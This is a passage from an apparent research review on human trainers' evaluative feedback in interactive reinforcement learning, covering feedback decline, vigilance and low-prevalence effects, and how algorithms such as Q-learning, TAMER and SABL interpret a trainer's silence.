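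However, the benchmark in this work is the best possible behaviour, regardless of what the learner usually does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that an optimal stretch of behaviour has zero regret and any other stretch has positive regret. If a trainer gave evaluative feedback on that basis in the two-action example, the good action would earn 0 and the bad one −1, however often the agent took each, so there would be no praise that could shrink as the agent improved.

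The average size of this trainer's feedback would still fall, from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.01 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, because the agent makes fewer errors. Total feedback can therefore decline even if the trainer's standard stays the same. To show that feedback depends on the policy, researchers have to track how trainers respond to the same action over time.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, tried something similar with existing data from 50 people who had guided agents in three video games. Each person gave continuous ratings between −1 and 1 for five minutes in a bowling game and for ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen suspected that people's standards rise during training, so that someone who at first rewards an agent for exploring may later punish it for exploring because they expect it to head for the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues call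 this reversal policy shaping.

To check, Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to turn each short stretch of play into a list of numbers, then plotted the stretches so that similar ones lay close together. Neighbouring points often had very different ratings, though the pattern was weaker in bowling. They conclude that people's criteria shift as their expectations change. But they coloured the points by rating, not by time, so the plots show that ratings of similar behaviour vary, but not that they fell as the agent improved. A distracted evaluator would produce the same scatter, and so would a network whose numbers didn't capture a difference the person thought important.

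Their learning method compares stretches of play only within windows of ten ratings, or about five seconds. When the feedback was of good quality, agents trained this way did better than agents trained to fit the raw ratings directly. That would make sense if people's standards drift over a session, because a standard has little time to change within one window. But the method also turns each window into 45 comparisons and treats small differences as ties, and either of these might help with ratings that are merely noisy.

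## Satisficing, fatigue and rare errors as rival causes

A trainer whose standards never change may still give less feedback as training goes on. They might decide that the agent is good enough, get tired or bored, or stop noticing errors because they have become so rare. Any of these can leave the same record of falling feedback as a trainer who uses praise to mark improvement. The causes differ in how the trainer responds when a well-trained agent makes a mistake.

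### What happens after a late error

Suppose the virtual dog has walked correctly to the yellow square for half an hour and then makes a mistake. The mistake might be small, such as taking a slightly longer route, or large, such as walking through the green squares.

If feedback measures the advantage, the trainer should criticise either mistake more sharply than at the start, as in the two-action example.

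Satisficing means stopping once the result is acceptable, even if it could be better. A satisficing trainer would object to the green squares but let the longer route pass. Isbell and colleagues suggested something similar about Cobot's users, that they saw no need to punish an occasional mistake. A more extreme satisficer stops watching once the dog is good enough, and then misses large errors too.

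Fatigue depends on how long the trainer has been working. A tired or bored trainer should miss errors of all sizes, even if the dog never improved. If rarity is the cause, a trainer who sees one error in every hundred steps should miss a larger share of errors than one who sees fifty in every hundred, even if both have just started.

| Cause | Small late error | Large late error | Tired trainer, agent that never improved | Fresh trainer, skilled agent |
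| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise marks improvement | Sharper criticism than before | Sharper criticism than before | Same criticism as at the start | Sharp criticism, once they know how good the agent is |
| Satisficing | No response | Criticism | Criticism of small and large errors | No response to small errors |
| Fatigue | Often missed | Often missed | Many misses | Few misses |
| Rarity | Often missed | Often missed | Few misses | Many misses |

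More than one of these causes may of course be at work in the same trainer.

### Teachers and critics

Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents* (2012), looked for satisficing among undergraduates who trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris. The students had one key for praise and one for criticism, and could press repeatedly to strengthen the signal, up to 4 in either direction. The researchers told 27 of them that the agent was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 to critique a recording of an agent learning, although these students were really training an agent too.

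The researchers' leading prediction was that people who knew they were teaching would "satisfice aggressively", cutting their feedback sharply once the agent seemed to be doing reasonably well. If so, the critics might train better agents without knowing it. Some researchers instead expected the teachers to be more engaged and therefore give more feedback.

Neither prediction came true. Over nine blocks of 80 moves, the researchers found no difference between the groups in how often people gave feedback, or in how that frequency changed from block to block. They also froze each agent's policy after every block, had the agent play 20 games, and found no difference between the groups in lines cleared.

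A study with too few people can miss a real difference, so Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. These compare how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a range of possible differences. The factors favoured no difference, at 4.28 for final performance and 4.67 for feedback frequency. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 82% confident that the groups gave feedback equally often. By convention, a factor above 3 counts as substantial evidence, but a modest difference remains quite possible.

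The experiment counts against the idea that people sharply cut their feedback because they know they are teaching. It provides much less evidence about satisficing in general, because critics may also lose interest in rating moves once the player seems competent. If both groups satisficed equally, comparing them would not reveal it. The comparison would not reveal the effects of fatigue or rare errors either, because both groups rated the same number of moves by agents of similar skill.

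The instructions may also have discouraged satisficing. The researchers told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, which is close to asking them to judge every move, and people responded very often. In the next experiment, they told people to press a key "if you feel it is necessary" to reward or punish the agent, and the baseline rate of feedback was lower. That wording would test satisficing more fairly, but the researchers used it only with people who knew they were teaching.

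Some agents may never have played well enough to satisfy their trainers. In the later experiment, 23 of 79 agents cleared at most one line per game after nine blocks, while 47 cleared more than 100. Many of those agents had made bad moves on purpose during training, so the share of failures may have been smaller in the first experiment. But trainers whose agents never played well had no reason to stop giving feedback, and including them in the average would hide some of the decline among the others.

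### Watching for a long time

The classic evidence on fatigue comes from people watching displays rather than training agents. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that British airborne radar observers in the Second World War missed more signs of submarines the longer they kept watch, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory.

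Shalev describes the resulting Clock Test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved round a blank white surface, one equal step every second, but 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skips. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, according to the National Academies, and then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. A break after the first half-hour restored it completely. Shalev adds that a telephone message after an hour, urging people to try harder, also sharply improved accuracy. Warning people to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone" had no effect.

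Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have confirmed it. According to the National Academies, it can begin within a few minutes if the task is very demanding, and it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. A training session can easily last that long.

However, the Clock Test doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the pointer skipped on only 1% of its moves, so everyone was watching for rare events from the start. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews an experiment that varied both time and rarity. Every two seconds, observers saw a row of six disks and reported whether it contained a target, a disk slightly larger than the rest. Targets appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials. Observers detected more targets, and gave more false alarms, when targets were more common.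 Both tended to fall with time on the task. Observers became more reluctant to report a target as time went on, especially when targets were rare. If trainers are similar, they should tire most quickly of watching an agent that rarely errs.

### What tiredness changes

A person who detects fewer targets may have become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions, calls the ability to tell them apart sensitivity and the amount of evidence required the criterion. Two experiments published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions about which one changes, and Klein and Feltmate show that the dispute has continued. They also take seriously the possibility that people sometimes stop paying attention.

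Each possibility predicts a different response to late errors. Suppose the evidence that a move is wrong follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for a correct move, 1 for a small error and 3 for a large one. A trainer who criticises whenever the evidence exceeds 0.5 catches about 69% of small errors and 99% of large ones. If tiredness raises this threshold to 1.5, they catch about 31% and 93%. If they keep the old threshold but look at only half the moves, they catch about 35% and 50%.

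A tired trainer with a stricter criterion for objecting looks much like a satisficer, who lets small errors pass but still objects to large ones. Tired trainers would miss large and small errors alike only if they stopped looking, or if large errors became as hard for them to recognise as small ones. This makes error size a weaker test for telling the two causes apart. It is therefore more important to include trainers whose agent never improves, because a satisficer would keep criticising such an agent and a tired trainer would not.

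*Beyond detection rate* argues that detection rates alone conceal this kind of bias. Researchers would therefore also need to count the correct moves that trainers criticise by mistake. In the example, mistaken criticism falls from 31% of correct moves to 7% under the stricter criterion, but only to about 15% if the trainer looks away half the time.

### Looking for rare things

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a skip in the Clock Test was over in a second, whereas people who screen luggage or medical scans can look at each image for as long as they like. Training a robot that moves in real time is more like the Clock Test, while rating a virtual dog that waits after each step is more like screening.

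People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if each image stays on screen until they respond. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using displays somewhat like those that airport screeners see. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

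Later experiments found the low prevalence effect in many other tasks, including searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in luggage and signs of disease in medical images (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners miss rare targets too, so professional training doesn't prevent the effect.

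In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast-screening radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, which kept the prevalence of cancer near 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

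Apart from prevalence, the two conditions differed because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less motivated in the laboratory, which would have reduced the difference between the conditions. Tiredness isn't an obvious explanation either, as the laboratory session took about three hours.

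*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Trainers might likewise notice an agent's obvious errors, however rare they are.

People may also miss a rare kind of target when targets in general are fairly common. In a game where players searched for 78 illegal items, they found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A trainer used to seeing an agent take long routes might therefore overlook the one time it does something quite different. However, the rare items in the game could also have been harder to recognise.

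### Why people miss them

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often see a rare target but have already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among pictures of other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without this option missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did, and 31% when 2% did. Those with the option missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of prevalence.

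That would help trainers, who can often respond a moment late. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn. Quick, habitual responses probably explain only some of the misses.

Boredom may explain many of the other misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials. The T appeared on 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. A quarter of the trials ended with a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On trials with a T, the 10% group also reported more mind wandering than the 50% group.

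In most of the comparisons, prevalence added little once the model included mind wandering. The best model of accuracy on trials with a target included no effect of prevalence, even on mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues think it too extreme to rule out a prevalence effect, given two decades of evidence for one, and conclude that prevalence acts partly through mind wandering and partly directly. They measured mind wandering but did not manipulate it, so something else, such as low effort, could have caused both the mind wandering and the misses.

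If this is right, rare errors and boredom are partly the same cause. A trainer watching a nearly perfect agent gets bored because so little goes wrong, and the boredom makes them miss errors. Even a fresh trainer could get bored quickly.

### How much of the decline rarity can explain

Missing rare errors makes little difference to the total amount of feedback. Suppose an agent errs on 50 of every 100 steps and the trainer misses 7% of the errors, as in the original experiment. The trainer then criticises 46.5 errors per 100 steps. If the agent improves to one error per 100 steps and the trainer misses 30%, the trainer criticises 0.7 errors per 100 steps. With a 7% miss rate, the figure would be 0.93, so nearly all of the decline comes from the agent making fewer errors. But each remaining error is more than four times as likely to go uncorrected.

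Rarity is also a poor explanation for the drop in praise that Ho and colleagues found for correct steps, because those steps become more common as the agent improves.

People may even become stricter as errors become rarer. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the first effect with a tendency to widen a category when clear examples of it become scarce. A trainer with this tendency would start to criticise steps they used to accept, as the advantage account also predicts.

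### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate these causes, researchers could fix the agent's moves in advance, as Ho and colleagues did. One group of trainers would get an agent that errs on half its steps throughout. A second group would get an agent that starts at that error rate but improves until it errs on 2 steps in 100. A third would get an agent that errs on 2 steps in 100 from the start. In every group, the agent would make the same test errors at the same times, such as one small and one large error after 5 minutes and again after 40. Trainers would be free to stay silent.

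If fatigue is the main cause, even trainers with the poor agent should miss more test errors after 40 minutes than after 5. If the rarity of errors is the main cause, trainers with the good agent should miss many test errors soon after they start, while trainers with the poor agent should still catch most of them at the end. If trainers are satisficing, they should ignore small errors by the good agent but keep criticising them in the poor one. If feedback equals the advantage, trainers should criticise the same error about twice as strongly in the good agent as in the poor one.

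Satisficing and rarity would be hard to tell apart, because both take effect when the agent is good. To help separate them, an experimenter could pause after a test error and ask the trainer whether the last move was a mistake. A trainer who saw the error and let it pass could say so. But Dewis and colleagues suspect that their own questions refocused people's attention, so it would be safest to ask only after the last test error.

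Researchers could also have fresh trainers take over the improved agent after 40 minutes. If the original trainers are just tired, the newcomers should catch more errors. But the newcomers might catch fewer, because they haven't practiced on frequent errors as the original trainers have. The National Academies report that people who start with frequent signals later detect more than people who start with rare ones, even when signals are then rare for both groups.

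Each trainer can be tested on only a few errors, because the errors must stay rare. If each trainer is tested on one late error, and the miss rates differ as much as the 10% and 31% that Fleck and Mitroff found, each group would need about 55 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is somewhat more than in either of Ho and colleagues' experiments with a scripted dog.

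Existing experiments contain parts of this design. MacGlashan and colleagues found that trainers scolded a mild error even in a dog that had been good, which is some evidence against satisficing, but those trainers could not stay silent. In Ho and colleagues' longer experiment, the dog made errors at the end, after a week of perfect walks, but there was no comparison group whose dog stayed bad. Knox and colleagues let trainers stay silent, but did not control how much each agent improved. None of these experiments combined all three features: separate groups for fixed and improving skill, late test errors, and the option to stay silent. It's unclear whether any other experiment has.

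## What a trainer's silence tells the learner

A trainer may give no feedback for a run of steps because they are satisfied, bored or out of the room, and the steps look the same to the agent's program in each case. However the program handles those steps, even by skipping them, it is in effect relying on a guess about why the trainer gave no feedback.

### Four readings

One choice is to record a silent step as a reward of zero. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that Cobot worked this way. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues that counted the trainer's signals as +0.5 or −0.5 and silence as 0. Each zero then lowers the average reward for an action that used to earn praise.

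A second choice is to treat a silent step as a missing label and leave the agent's estimates unchanged until the next signal, as TAMER does. COACH also leaves the policy unchanged on a silent step, because its update is proportional to the feedback.

In the remaining two readings, silence is evidence of approval or disapproval, depending on how the trainer gives feedback. Some trainers comment only on mistakes, so their silence implies approval. Others mainly reward correct behaviour. Many dog trainers, for example, give treats and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done the wrong thing.

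### Policy Shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, use the missing-label reading. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", which is accurate with probability C. If an action has received n more "right" labels than "wrong" ones in some state, the probability that it is right is

Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + (1 − C)ⁿ)

With C = 0.8, a lead of one label gives a probability of 0.8, and a lead of two gives about 0.94. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those the agent has learned from the task's own reward, such as a game score. A silent step leaves n unchanged, so the probability based on labels doesn't fall when the trainer stops praising an action. In two small video games, a simulated trainer who labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time still helped the agent, though much less than a perfect trainer who labelled every action.

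*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated trainer with 26 people, who watched recordings of the maze game Pac-Man and pressed one key for a good action and another for a bad one. On average, they stayed silent on 30% of actions. The researchers then trained agents on these labels, varying how silence was counted. Agents learned best when it counted as "good".

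The volunteers later judged mirrored versions of the same recordings. This time, the researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Counting silence as "good" still worked best, even for the second group. This suggests that an agent doesn't need to match its reading of silence to the trainers' instructions, although Zhang and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that it does.

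Silence can indicate a good action even if people don't mean it as approval. Cederborg and colleagues also trained agents on made-up data that labelled every recorded action "good" or every one "bad". The "good" labels worked better because the recorded players chose better actions than an agent moving at random. Silence would therefore have been a fairly reliable sign of a good action even if the volunteers had stayed silent at random.

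The same thing would happen with a well-trained agent whose trainer has stopped watching. If the agent is right on 95% of steps, a program that counts silence as approval will be right 95% of the time, but it will approve every error. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7. With that setting, if the agent made the same error five times and the program counted each silence as a "right" label, its estimate of the probability that the action is right would rise from 0.5 to about 0.99.

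### Modelling the trainer's habits

Loftin and colleagues let the reading depend on the trainer. In their model, the trainer first judges whether the action was correct and gets this wrong with probability ε. If they think it was correct, they withhold praise with probability μ⁺, and if they think it was wrong, they withhold criticism with probability μ⁻. These two numbers describe the trainer's habits, and together with ε they give the probability of each response:

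| Response | Action is correct | Action is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Criticism | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

The first of their two algorithms, SABL ("strategy-aware Bayesian learning"), starts by treating every action in a state as equally likely to be the one the trainer wants. After each step, it multiplies these probabilities by the matching entries in the table, rescales them so they add up to 1, and picks the most probable action next time.

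A programmer has to choose μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance, and the choice determines how SABL treats silence. If the two are equal, silence is equally likely after correct and wrong actions, so it has no effect. If μ⁺ is larger, silence counts as approval, and if μ⁻ is larger, it counts as disapproval. SABL does not use the strength of a signal, so it would not detect a change if a trainer's praise grew weaker but no less frequent.

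The second algorithm, I-SABL ("inferring SABL"), estimates the habits during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is correct in some states, the program can check how often the trainer was silent after correct and wrong actions there. It starts from a guess at the whole policy, works out which habits fit the session so far, and then picks for each state the action with the highest score:

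score = α × (praises − criticisms) + β × silences

The counts cover the times the agent took that action in that state. Leaving out a factor common to both weights, α is ln((1 − ε)/ε), and β is the average of

ln [((1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻) / (εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻)]

over all possible habits, weighted by how well each fits the session. The program repeats the two steps until the policy stops changing. A positive β makes silence count in an action's favour and a negative β makes it count against.

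### What trainers did

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms online with a cartoon dog that had to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Trainers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they decided when to end the session.

The first study compared SABL, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ set equal, with two programs that averaged +1 for praise and −1 for criticism. One skipped steps without feedback, and the other counted them as zero. Of 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), an earlier account of the study, reports that 51 of them finished at least two. SABL learned the correct response to all 12 points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the program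 that skipped steps without feedback and 19% for the one that counted them as zero.

With those settings SABL ignored silence too, so its lead must have come from something other than how it interpreted silence. One possibility is that it counted only the last signal on each step, which let trainers correct a mistake. The two averaging programs did about equally well, so counting silence as zero seems to have done little harm in such short sessions.

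The second study tests learning from silence more directly, because it compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL. Of the 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The researchers found no difference in how many steps the algorithms took to get half or three-quarters of the responses right. I-SABL's advantage appeared only later, as we would expect if it first had to learn the trainer's habits.

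These participants were well suited to I-SABL. Nearly all had some experience of training dogs, and in 62 of the 83 sessions the trainer began by praising most correct actions and ignoring most wrong ones. On Mechanical Turk, trainers followed this pattern in only 11% of 519 sessions with a dog, robot, snake or arrow. In 86%, they responded to most correct actions and most wrong ones, which would leave I-SABL less silence to learn from.

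Trainers whose praise has faded but who still object to mistakes should criticise most errors and leave most correct actions without praise. This pattern of quiet approval was rare in both groups, appearing in only 6 of the volunteers' 227 sessions and 4 of the 519 on Mechanical Turk.

Loftin and colleagues also classified each half of the volunteers' sessions separately. In 216 sessions, the trainer praised most of the correct actions during the first half, and the share praised fell below 50% during the second half in only 5 of these. This is little sign of feedback decline, but the volunteers could end a session as soon as the dog knew its task, so they had no need to keep watching a competent dog in silence. On average, they ended the session within about four minutes.

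Loftin and colleagues simulated a trainer who stayed silent after 90% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones. The agent had to identify which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted on a 15-by-15 grid. SABL took an average of 191 steps to find the policy when it ignored silence and 51 when it was programmed with the trainer's habits. I-SABL, which had to infer those habits, took 76 steps and needed only about 15 explicit signals. As the agent improved, the trainer gave fewer signals, but the agent kept learning from the silence. When SABL was programmed with the opposite habits, it failed to find the policy in most runs.

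### The same silence from different trainers

The simulated trainers never changed their habits, whereas the trainers of interest here do. Suppose an action is as likely to be right as wrong before the trainer responds, and ignore the trainer's errors of judgement. Then

probability correct after silence = μ⁺ / (μ⁺ + μ⁻)

Early in training, an attentive trainer might be silent after 20% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones. Later, the trainer might praise correct actions much less but still object to errors. Or they might mostly stop watching and miss both kinds of action equally often.

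| Trainer | Silent after correct actions | Silent after wrong actions | Probability correct after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive, praises often | 20% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Attentive, praise has tapered | 80% | 10% | 0.89 |
| No longer watching | 80% | 80% | 0.5 |

Silence is therefore most informative when an attentive trainer has tapered their praise, and it tells the learner nothing once attention has gone.

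As the agent becomes more skilled, how often the trainer is silent becomes a worse guide to whether the agent has the tapering trainer or the inattentive one. If the agent is right on half its steps, the tapering trainer is silent on 45% of all steps and the inattentive trainer on 80%, so the two are easy to tell apart. If the agent is right on 95% of its steps, the figures are 76.5% and 80%.

A learner that assumes its trainer's habits are fixed can go wrong in either direction. Loftin and colleagues used SABL with settings for a trainer who praises correct actions and ignores wrong ones (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9, ε = 0.05). With these settings, each praise multiplies the odds in favour of an action by 19, and each silence divides them by about 6. If the trainer later praises fewer than about 38% of correct actions, the silences outweigh the praise and the agent gradually unlearns the behaviour.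 This happens even though SABL never treats silence as a reward of zero.

I-SABL can go wrong in the other direction when a trainer leaves. Suppose the trainer has been silent after 8 of 40 correct actions and 2 of 20 wrong ones, the 20% and 10% of the first row. The trainer then leaves the room, and the agent takes 100 more actions that its program considers correct. Silence follows each one, so the trainer now appears to have been silent after 108 of 140 correct actions, or 77%. The agent has made no errors that its program recognises, so the figure for wrong actions stays at 10%. With these estimates, silence after a new action implies a probability of about 0.89 that the action was correct, when the true figure is 0.5. The agent would reach the same 0.89 with an attentive trainer who had tapered their praise.

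Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for trainers changing their habits, and they suggest extending it. Some of their participants described such changes. One rewarded every success and ignored mistakes at first, then punished mistakes once the dog had learned what to do. Another started rewarding correct responses only at random as the dog improved, and continued to ignore incorrect ones. Both changes alter what silence means partway through a session. Giving more weight to recent steps would help the learner follow these changes, but it would not help with the trainer who left the room, because the recent steps contain no recognised errors.

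### Signs that someone is watching

The tapering trainer and the inattentive one differ most in how they respond to errors. In the example, the tapering trainer criticises 90% of errors and the inattentive one criticises 20%. Both praise 20% of correct actions, so praise doesn't help to tell them apart.

Suppose the learner thinks the two equally likely and the agent then repeats an action that the trainer has already shown to be wrong. If the trainer criticises it, the probability that they are attentive rises to 0.82, and if they say nothing, it falls to 0.11. This changes how much the next silence is worth:

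| Response to the known error | Probability that the trainer is attentive | Probability that a new action is correct after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No known error yet | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Criticism | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Silence | 0.11 | 0.53 |

The calculation assumes that the trainer's attention hasn't changed since the known error. Attention can fade within minutes, so the learner should give a criticism less weight as it gets older. A skilled agent makes few errors, so the most recent criticism it received will often be old.

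The program could instead ask the trainer whether the last action was right. An answer labels the action and shows that the trainer is there, while a failure to answer is much stronger evidence of absence than ordinary silence. But the question may also bring back the trainer's wandering attention, as Dewis and colleagues suspected of the questions in their visual-search experiment. An answer therefore doesn't show that the trainer was watching during the silent steps before it.

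An interface can also distinguish deliberate silence from a trainer's absence by requiring a response to every move. On the virtual dog's slider, a zero meant that someone had chosen "Do Nothing". But trainers then can't save effort by tapering their feedback, and a bored trainer could still choose "Do Nothing" without looking.

Some researchers have tried not to rely on deliberate responses. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues that allows for trainers who may not be paying attention. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews work on using brain activity as feedback, usually recorded by electrodes on the scalp. People who see an error tend to produce a characteristic signal, with a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds later and a positive peak after 200 to 500 milliseconds. Researchers have also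 used slower brain rhythms to estimate attention and fatigue.

In principle, such recordings could show whether a silent trainer was watching, and whether they noticed an error and let it pass. But a program has to classify the signals and sometimes gets them wrong, which matters most when the agent rarely errs. Suppose the program detects 80% of the errors a trainer notices but also flags 5% of correct actions. If the agent errs on one step in a hundred and the trainer notices every error, only about 14% of the flagged actions would be errors.

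## Algorithms that treat feedback as reward or as a label

Over time, a trainer may praise a correct action less strongly or stop praising it altogether. Q-learning, which treats feedback as reward, can lose a behaviour in either case. TAMER, which treats each signal as a label for the action it follows, usually ignores silence but can lose a behaviour when praise gets weaker.

### Q-learning when praise stops

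After each step, Q-learning changes its estimate of the action's value, Q(s,a), by

ΔQ(s,a) = α [f + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here f is the feedback, s′ is the state the agent reaches, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate for any action in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. In their grid-world tests, MacGlashan and colleagues used α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99.

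Now take an action that ends the walk, such as the virtual dog's last step onto the yellow square. Nothing follows it, so the rule becomes

new Q = old Q + α (f − old Q)

Suppose the trainer praises this step with +1 until its estimate reaches 1, then stops giving feedback. If the program records silence as zero, each visit removes a fifth of the estimate, which falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. If another final action in the same state has an estimate of 0.5, an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will switch away from the correct step after the fourth silent visit.

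If the trainer is still silent, trying the wrong action once cuts its estimate from 0.5 to 0.4, just below the correct step's 0.41, so the agent switches back. It then keeps alternating between the two while both estimates shrink towards zero. An agent that was right every time is now right half the time, although the trainer hasn't criticised the correct step or praised the wrong one.

In behavioural extinction, the agent keeps taking the correct action and records a reward of zero each time. The estimated value of that action falls until it no longer exceeds that of the alternative, whose estimate has not changed since the agent last tried it.

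Silence also weakens the effect of criticism. An action's estimate of −1 rises to −0.41 after four visits without feedback. *Learning Something from Nothing* points out that it is unclear whether an agent that receives a zero should keep its behavior, since 0 is better than −1, or change it, since it might have earned +1. In Q-learning, a zero raises a negative estimate and lowers a positive one, whatever the trainer meant by it.

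### When the order of actions survives

Repeated zeros from a silent trainer move the estimate for a final action towards zero but never past it. If the trainer has criticised every alternative, the estimate for the correct action therefore stays higher than the others however long the silence lasts. The agent may stop choosing the correct action only if some alternative has a positive estimate, which could easily happen if the trainer praised an imperfect action early on because it was an improvement at the time.

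The order can also hold if the trainer stops praising the steps along the way but still praises the dog's arrival. With γ = 0.99, praise of +1 on arrival gives the step before the last a value of 0.99 and the one before that 0.98. A coded reward function is often zero everywhere except at the goal, and Q-learning works well with it.

If the trainer also stops praising the dog for arriving, the estimates fall first at the end of the route and then at earlier steps. On a two-step route with starting estimates of 0.99 for the first step and 1 for the second, four walks without praise lower the second estimate to 0.41 but the first only to 0.81, because the first follows the second with a delay. The dog would still set off correctly but go wrong near the goal.

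Weaker praise may do little to prevent this. If praise for the final step drops from 1 to 0.25 and stays there, the estimate falls to 0.85, 0.73, 0.63, 0.56 and then just under 0.5, so the agent switches to the rival after five visits instead of four. In the long run, the agent keeps choosing the correct step only if the new level of praise is above the rival's estimate. Praising less often has a similar effect, since praise of +1 on a quarter of visits also averages 0.25 per visit.

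### TAMER when praise weakens

In the TAMER algorithm that Knox and Stone published in 2009, the program subtracts the predicted feedback, Ĥ(s,a), from the actual feedback, h, and adjusts its model to reduce this error. If the model is a simple table with one entry for each state and action, the rule is

new Ĥ = old Ĥ + α (h − old Ĥ)

This has the same form as the Q-learning rule for a final action, but the program skips the update when h is zero. Knox and Stone skip it because the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have been satisfied with the policy and quit.

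Giving no feedback therefore does no harm here, but weak praise can. Suppose the model predicts +4 for the correct action and +3 for another action, and the trainer gives the correct action a single +1. With α = 0.5, the prediction for the correct action moves halfway to the new label and becomes 2.5. The other action now has the higher prediction, so the agent switches to it just after the trainer has praised the correct one. With α = 0.2, the switch would take two +1 labels, which would lower the prediction to 3.4 and then to 2.92.

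With this algorithm, weaker praise lowers the prediction further, but a rating of exactly zero leaves it unchanged. If a slider allowed a rating of +0.1, one such rating would cut the prediction from 4 to 2.05. A trainer who tapers their praise by not responding to some moves therefore does no harm, but one who presses the key once instead of four times lowers the prediction. The students who trained Tetris agents for Knox and colleagues in 2012 could do either.

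If the trainer is still watching, they can quickly correct the mistake. The agent takes the rival action, the trainer gives it −1, and the prediction for that action falls from 3 to 1, so the agent goes back to the correct action. But if the trainer leaves just after the weak praise, the agent will keep taking the wrong action, because skipping silent steps leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, even when that order is wrong.

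As with Q-learning, this can happen only if the rival action has a positive estimate. Knox and Stone point out that the predictions don't have to match the trainer's feedback exactly, as long as they rank the actions in the same order. If a trainer halved all their praise and criticism, a linear model (one that predicts feedback from a weighted sum of features) fitted to the new signals would halve all its predictions, and the agent would choose the same actions. The danger is uneven fading, where praise shrinks for the actions the agent has mastered while the predictions for other actions stay the same.

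### The TurtleBot demonstration

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on the wheeled robot, a TurtleBot. They wanted it to stay still whenever a pink ball was present and to move forward if only a cylinder was present. First they showed it the ball alone and rewarded it for staying still by rapidly pressing a button many times, which added up to a large signal. Then they showed it the cylinder alone and trained it to move forward.

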